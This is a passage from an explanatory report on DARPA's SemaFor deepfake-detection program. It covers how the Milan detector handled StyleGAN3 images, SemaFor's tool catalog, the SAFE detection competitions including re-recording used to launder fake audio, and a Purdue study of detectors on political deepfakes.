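The statement that the teams had no knowledge of the architecture also needs some qualification. NVIDIA researchers first posted a paper about StyleGAN3 in June 2021, probably about four months before the joint release, since Kitware set up the public page for its detector that October. Any team still working on its detector could have read the paper. This probably made little difference to the results, because GAN-Scanner's early version predates the paper and nothing in the Milan method depends on StyleGAN3's design.

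### How new StyleGAN3 was

A more serious limitation is that StyleGAN3 was closely related to a generator the detectors had already encountered. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) built it by modifying StyleGAN2, NVIDIA's previous model, step by step. In StyleGAN2, fine details such as hair tended to stay at the same pixel positions when the face moved. The researchers traced this to careless signal processing inside the generator and redesigned its filters so that the details moved with the face. They left the discriminator unchanged, and the images were about as realistic as before.

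The Milan team's training data included StyleGAN2 fakes based on the same three image collections as the test. The team's largest training set had about 116,000 real images from those collections and 200,000 fakes from StyleGAN2 and four other generators. So the fakes in the test came from a new version of a familiar generator and showed familiar subjects. Christodorescu and colleagues say the experiment mimicked an adversary who develops a novel GAN architecture, but such an architecture could differ much more from StyleGAN2.

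Still, the test wasn't trivial, because Karras and colleagues had changed how the generator processes signals, which could easily have removed the traces that pixel detectors rely on. Similarity between generators doesn't guarantee detection, either. GAN-Scanner caught only 27 to 38% of images from MobileStyleGAN, a compact variant of StyleGAN2, well below its results for StyleGAN3.

### Meaning or signal traces?

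DARPA had founded SemaFor on the idea that meaning would be harder to fake than pixels, but its best-known success seems to have come from pixels. The Milan detector works as follows:

1. Train five neural networks on different sets of images. The sets differ in their subjects, generators or compression, so that the networks learn different clues.
2. Cut the suspect image into about 200 patches of 128 by 128 pixels, and have each network score every patch. A positive score means synthetic.
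3. If a network gives every patch a negative score, use the lowest as that network's score for the image. If any patch is positive, use the highest.
4. Average the five scores.

If a network scores three patches at −3, −2 and +1, for example, it gives the image +1. One suspicious patch is enough to flag the image, just as DARPA argued that one semantic error is enough to expose a fake. Mandelli and colleagues chose this rule because real photographs are easier to collect and change less than fakes, so a network should recognize them more reliably. They accepted that the rule would cause a few extra false alarms.

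The detector couldn't easily find mismatched earrings. A patch covers only a small part of a high-resolution portrait, and no step compares one patch with another. The scores for the separate networks also suggest that they relied on signal traces. The table gives AUCs rounded to two decimals:

| Training images | Human faces | Human faces, resized and compressed | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
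| Animal faces only, without compression | 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Human faces only, with compression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| All five networks combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first network was trained only on animal pictures, yet it separated real and fake human faces almost perfectly, so it almost certainly wasn't relying on how human faces should look. Resizing and compression pushed its AUC below 0.5, the level of random guessing, even though they leave features such as eyes and earrings in place. The network trained on human faces handled compression well but did little better than chance on animals. Combining the networks worked because each made up for the others' weaknesses.

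Other detectors in the experiment may have come closer to what DARPA had in mind. Luebke mentions some that looked for inconsistencies or asymmetries. GAN-Scanner tried to reproduce the suspect face with StyleGAN2, on the theory that a generator can copy a generated face more exactly than a real one. This method requires knowledge of a particular family of generators but no understanding of the scene. Person-of-interest models probably fit SemaFor's idea better than either approach, since they check whether someone's movements match how that person usually moves.

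The experiment shows that DARPA had dismissed low-level traces too early. A skilled adversary may be able to mask them, but the detector could still use them to identify fakes from a generator it hadn't been trained on. The experiment doesn't refute the semantic argument, because the fakes were single portraits with no text or sound that could conflict with the image.

Errors within a single picture have become less dependable signs of fakery. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* that newer video generators increasingly defeat "traditional semantic inconsistency markers". Several of them work at Systems & Technology Research, one of SemaFor's threat teams. They also organized the SAFE challenge, a competition for detectors of synthetic video, which didn't measure this trend. They did find that ordinary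 processing such as recompression made the detectors less accurate, probably because it damages signal traces.

Combining semantic and pixel-level evidence seems to help, as neither looks sufficient on its own. *CO-SPY* (2025) presents an image detector that uses both semantic features, such as the number of fingers on a hand, and differences in pixel values. Its average accuracy was about 11 to 34 percentage points higher than that of existing detectors trained under the same conditions.

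Checking whether a story matches its pictures may stay useful for longer than looking for mismatched earrings or extra fingers. Better generators will draw hands correctly, but they won't help a forger who puts a false caption on a genuine photograph. A forger who generates the text and pictures together could still make them agree, and the defender would then need outside evidence, such as weather records or other people's photographs of the event.

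## Release to outside users since 2024, and how the detectors now perform

In March 2024, with SemaFor in its final phase, DARPA invited companies and universities to build on the results. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) credits MediFor and SemaFor with "hundreds of analytics and methods". An analytic is a single tool for detecting or analyzing fakes. DARPA also announced a free catalog of tools and a series of public competitions.

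### The catalog

SemaFor's *About Analytic Catalog* lists 17 tools:

| Media | Tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 6 | Detect synthetic audio (four versions of one detector) or recognize the output of a particular voice generator (two tools) |
| Text | 5 | Detect machine-written text, tweets and news; study political bias in language models; characterize misinformation |
| Images | 4 | Detect GAN images, identify the generator, or find spliced areas |
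| Video | 1 | Looks for signs of warping around a face |
| News articles with images | 1 | Matches an article to one of 30 news sources |

DARPA planned to add tools as they matured, but in August 2026 the catalog's last listed update was still 19 March 2024. The source code for the four versions of the audio detector was still "to be published soon".

A few of the tools give an analyst visual evidence. One face detector, which uses the same method as GAN-Scanner, displays StyleGAN2's closest match beside the suspect face. The splice detector produces a map of the pixels that may have come from another picture.

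The news tool is an example of attribution. News websites compress their pictures in distinctive ways, so the tool measures an article's picture compression and matches it to the site that fits best. This could expose an article that a forger falsely credited to a well-known site. But the tool treats every article as coming from one of its 30 sources, so it can't identify a forger's own website.

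None of the 17 descriptions mentions comparing a story's text with its pictures, which was the main example in Turek's slides for bidders. The image tools are old. The splice detector dates from MediFor and was last trained in 2020, and another tool predates both StyleGAN3 and diffusion models. Diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, have largely replaced GANs. Kitware's *Open Source Tools for Fighting Disinformation* mentions that the company had developed methods for diffusion images and planned to add newer techniques to the catalog, but no entry covers them.

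### Public competitions and the agreement with UL

DARPA scheduled four competitions for 2024, called the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations (AI FORCE). Contestants would detect AI-generated images in May and June, identify the model that generated an image in June, analyze talking-head videos in July, and detect synthetic audio in August.

Many synthetic videos are legitimate, such as those that use avatars in video calls and training courses. In SemaFor's July task, *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, contestants therefore had to work out whether the person on screen was also controlling the avatar, or whether someone else was the "puppeteer". Person-of-interest models seem well suited to this, since an avatar that copies someone's movements may also copy their mannerisms. The answer would still be only a clue to whether the video was authorized, because people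 can let an actor control their avatar.

The program's website lists the tasks and dates for AI FORCE but no winners or scores. SemaFor ended in September 2024. On 5 March 2025, DARPA announced an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organization UL Research Institutes. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the institute would run AI FORCE, announce its results and award research grants at academic conferences. Corvey said the institute's experience testing products in complex social settings made it an ideal fit.

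DARPA said in the same announcement that it had been moving SemaFor's technology into the US government and helping industry commercialize it. It didn't name an agency that had adopted a tool or a product that contained one. Adoption by government or industry is therefore not publicly documented, but it may have happened, since intelligence agencies rarely disclose which software they use. The documented users are mostly researchers, who have compared newer detectors against SemaFor's.

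### Synthetic speech

*Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace* draws on SemaFor to report results for 111 evaluation tasks, and it calls for tools that explain their findings and take context into account. Only the program's own teams could take part in SemaFor's evaluations. The Digital Safety Research Institute opened its tests to everyone through SAFE, a series of competitions it sponsored and organized with Drexel University and two companies that had worked on SemaFor, Aptima and Systems & Technology Research.

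*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition in detecting synthetic speech. Teams submitted software, and the organizers ran it offline on recordings the teams never heard. The basic test had 4,200 real clips from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls and Japanese shortwave radio, and 2,600 clips from 13 speech generators.

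Two SemaFor detectors provided the baseline, a balanced accuracy of 0.83 (0.5 is chance). The organizers had adjusted the difficulty to produce that score, so it doesn't independently measure how good the detectors were, but it can be compared with the entrants' scores. Only the team from the Politecnico di Milano beat the baseline, with 0.87, and the next best team scored 0.77.

The organizers also tested the software on fakes that they had altered. The Milan team did best on all three tasks:

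| Synthetic speech | Balanced accuracy | Fakes caught | Real clips passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.87 | 79% | 95% |
| After ordinary processing, such as compression | 0.80 | 67% | 93% |
| After "laundering" to avoid detection | 0.66 | 39% | 92% |

Laundering meant adding car noise or an echo, playing the clip through a speaker and recording it again, or doing all three. Replaying and re-recording alone reduced the Milan detector's balanced accuracy to 0.62. This would be slow for thousands of clips, but someone faking a single phone call from a politician would need to re-record only one.

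The organizers altered only the fakes, so the last column doesn't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag a real recording that someone had compressed or re-recorded. The false alarm rate could be much higher in practice.

Practicing on the test helped the teams a great deal. They could submit up to five times a day and see their scores on part of the data, broken down by anonymous source. Every team's first entry scored below 0.65, and Milan's score rose from 0.52 to 0.87. Some early entries may have been trial runs, but Trapeznikov and colleagues see the low first scores as a sign that detectors still generalize poorly. They point out that real users may have no correct answers for retraining or adjusting a detector.

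### Synthetic video

The video competition had a similar design, with 13 generators and 21 sources of real video. The organizers gave ten of the generators the same 100 starting frames and descriptions, taken from real footage, so that the fakes would resemble the real videos. A detector therefore couldn't do well just by learning, for example, that drone footage was usually real.

GRIP-UNINA, the Naples group that had worked on both DARPA programs, had the best AUC, 0.93. It had trained its detector on images from four generators, none of which were in the test. Trapeznikov and colleagues considered this generalization surprisingly good, and they attribute some of the top teams' success to a training method called autoencoding. A team passes a real image through the part of a generator that compresses and then reconstructs images. The copy shows the same scene but contains traces of the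 reconstruction, so the detector has to learn those traces rather than the subject.

The detectors still did not generalize fully. The top five had an average AUC of 0.94 on generators for which the teams had received feedback, but 0.84 on those the organizers had held back.

Ordinary processing reduced the detectors' performance more. The Naples detector's AUC fell to 0.82 on videos that the organizers had resized, recompressed, blurred or otherwise altered. A common form of recompression reduced the top five teams' average AUC from 0.88 to 0.77, and filming the video from a screen reduced it to 0.62. In this test the organizers processed the real videos too, and filming those from a screen increased false alarms. This supports the suspicion that the speech results would have been worse if the organizers had also re-recorded the real clips.

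On unprocessed videos, the Naples detector caught 84% of the fakes and correctly passed 88% of the real videos, so its false alarm rate was 12%. Those figures sound respectable, but they would make it nearly useless for screening a large website. Suppose a site has a million videos and 1% are synthetic:

- Of the 10,000 synthetic videos, the detector flags 8,400 and misses 1,600.
- Of the 990,000 real videos, it wrongly flags 118,800.
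- Of the 127,200 flagged videos, 8,400 are synthetic, or about 7%.

With the lower scores for processed videos (66% of fakes caught and 18% false alarms), only about 4% of the flags would be right.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of the videos are synthetic. Hany Farid, who helped develop person-of-interest models, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026) that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. If half of the million videos were synthetic, the detector would flag 420,000 fakes and 60,000 real videos, so about 88% of its flags would be right. The same detector could therefore be helpful for checking viral political clips but useless for screening every family video that people upload.

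If 1% of the videos are synthetic, the detector would have to keep its false alarm rate below about 0.85% while catching 84% of the fakes for half of its flags to be right. No detector in the competition could work at a false alarm rate below 1%. Trapeznikov and colleagues conclude that screening at internet scale would still leave people "flooded with false alarms".

The Digital Safety Research Institute then held a competition for detecting and locating edits in images, which had been one of MediFor's weakest areas. Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026) announced that the university's team had won every task. The ranking shows only that the team did better than its rivals, and every team, including the winner, may have found the edits hard to locate.

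### Political deepfakes

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos of political content from social media. They ran every detector as released, without retraining it. Competition organizers usually make the fakes themselves, so they know which items are real. In this study, ten professional annotators labeled each item, and experts on political deepfakes then checked the doubtful cases.

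The systems tested included three SemaFor detectors, 12 academic detectors, nine commercial tools and ten AI models that can answer questions about images. The table gives AUCs. In both the academic and commercial groups, the best performer on images was not the best on videos.

| Detector | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection (SemaFor) | 0.425 | 0.660 |
| Kitware's detector (SemaFor) | 0.572 | 0.535 |
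| GANAttribution (SemaFor) | 0.298 | 0.506 |
| Best academic detector | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Best commercial tool | 0.962 | 0.780 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 0.966 | 0.853 |

On images, two of the SemaFor detectors had an AUC below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. GANAttribution ranked a real image as more suspicious than a fake about 70% of the time. At the standard threshold, Kitware's detector classified 99.4% of the fake images as real. In 2021, Kitware had reported an AUC of 0.92 for a detector on StyleGAN3 images.

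Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low scores. SemaFor's teams trained the detectors on images from a narrow range of generators, and the tools may not have been updated since the program ended. The academic detectors were trained on a newer collection of images from many generators, and companies regularly update their products.

There is a good defense of the SemaFor tools, which the researchers largely accept. The teams had built them for particular older generators, and GANAttribution is meant to identify which GAN made an image. But the test also counted Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons as fakes, and a GAN detector shouldn't be expected to recognize a cartoon. The researchers reply that ordinary users don't know how an image was made, so they can't choose the right specialized tool. That is a fair criticism of offering these tools to the public, but it doesn't show that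 SemaFor's methods were bad. The test also left out the Milan detector that had done so well on StyleGAN3.

The table's comparison is rougher than it looks. The paper counts 214 fake images and 18 real ones, but the error rates of most commercial tools imply 200 fakes and 32 real images. The error rates of the SemaFor and academic detectors imply only 173 fakes and 15 real images, probably because the researchers left out pictures in which their software couldn't find a face. With 15 real images, Kitware's score has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so it is compatible with random guessing. The gap between Kitware's detector and the best commercial tools is still much too wide to be due to chance.

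The paper's "FAR" is also easy to misread. It means false acceptance rate, the share of fakes that a detector accepts as real, rather than false alarm rate. One passage wrongly cites a FAR of 66% as evidence that Hive Moderation, a commercial tool, tends to call real videos fake. The tool was right about only 44.5% of the videos, most of which were fake, so it must have missed many fakes.

The commercial results were uneven too. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%, but four of the nine tools were less than 65% accurate on images. Over 80% of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been over 80% accurate. All three commercial tools tested on videos were less accurate than such a program.

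GPT-5, a general-purpose model, did better than any specialized detector on videos. Lin and colleagues think paid models like this one may benefit from looking up information online. If so, GPT-5 may have recognized some well-known fakes from news coverage, and it might do worse on a new one. Still, searching for outside information is a sensible way to check a political video, and it's close to what DARPA had in mind with semantic forensics.

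The commercial tests took place in September 2025, and generators have improved since. Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Farid said deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he created. This is one expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but Farid has spent much of his career building such tools. He also said he no longer trusted his own eyes, and PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) had described similar doubts a month earlier. This makes false alarms more serious, because a person still has to decide which of the flagged videos are real.
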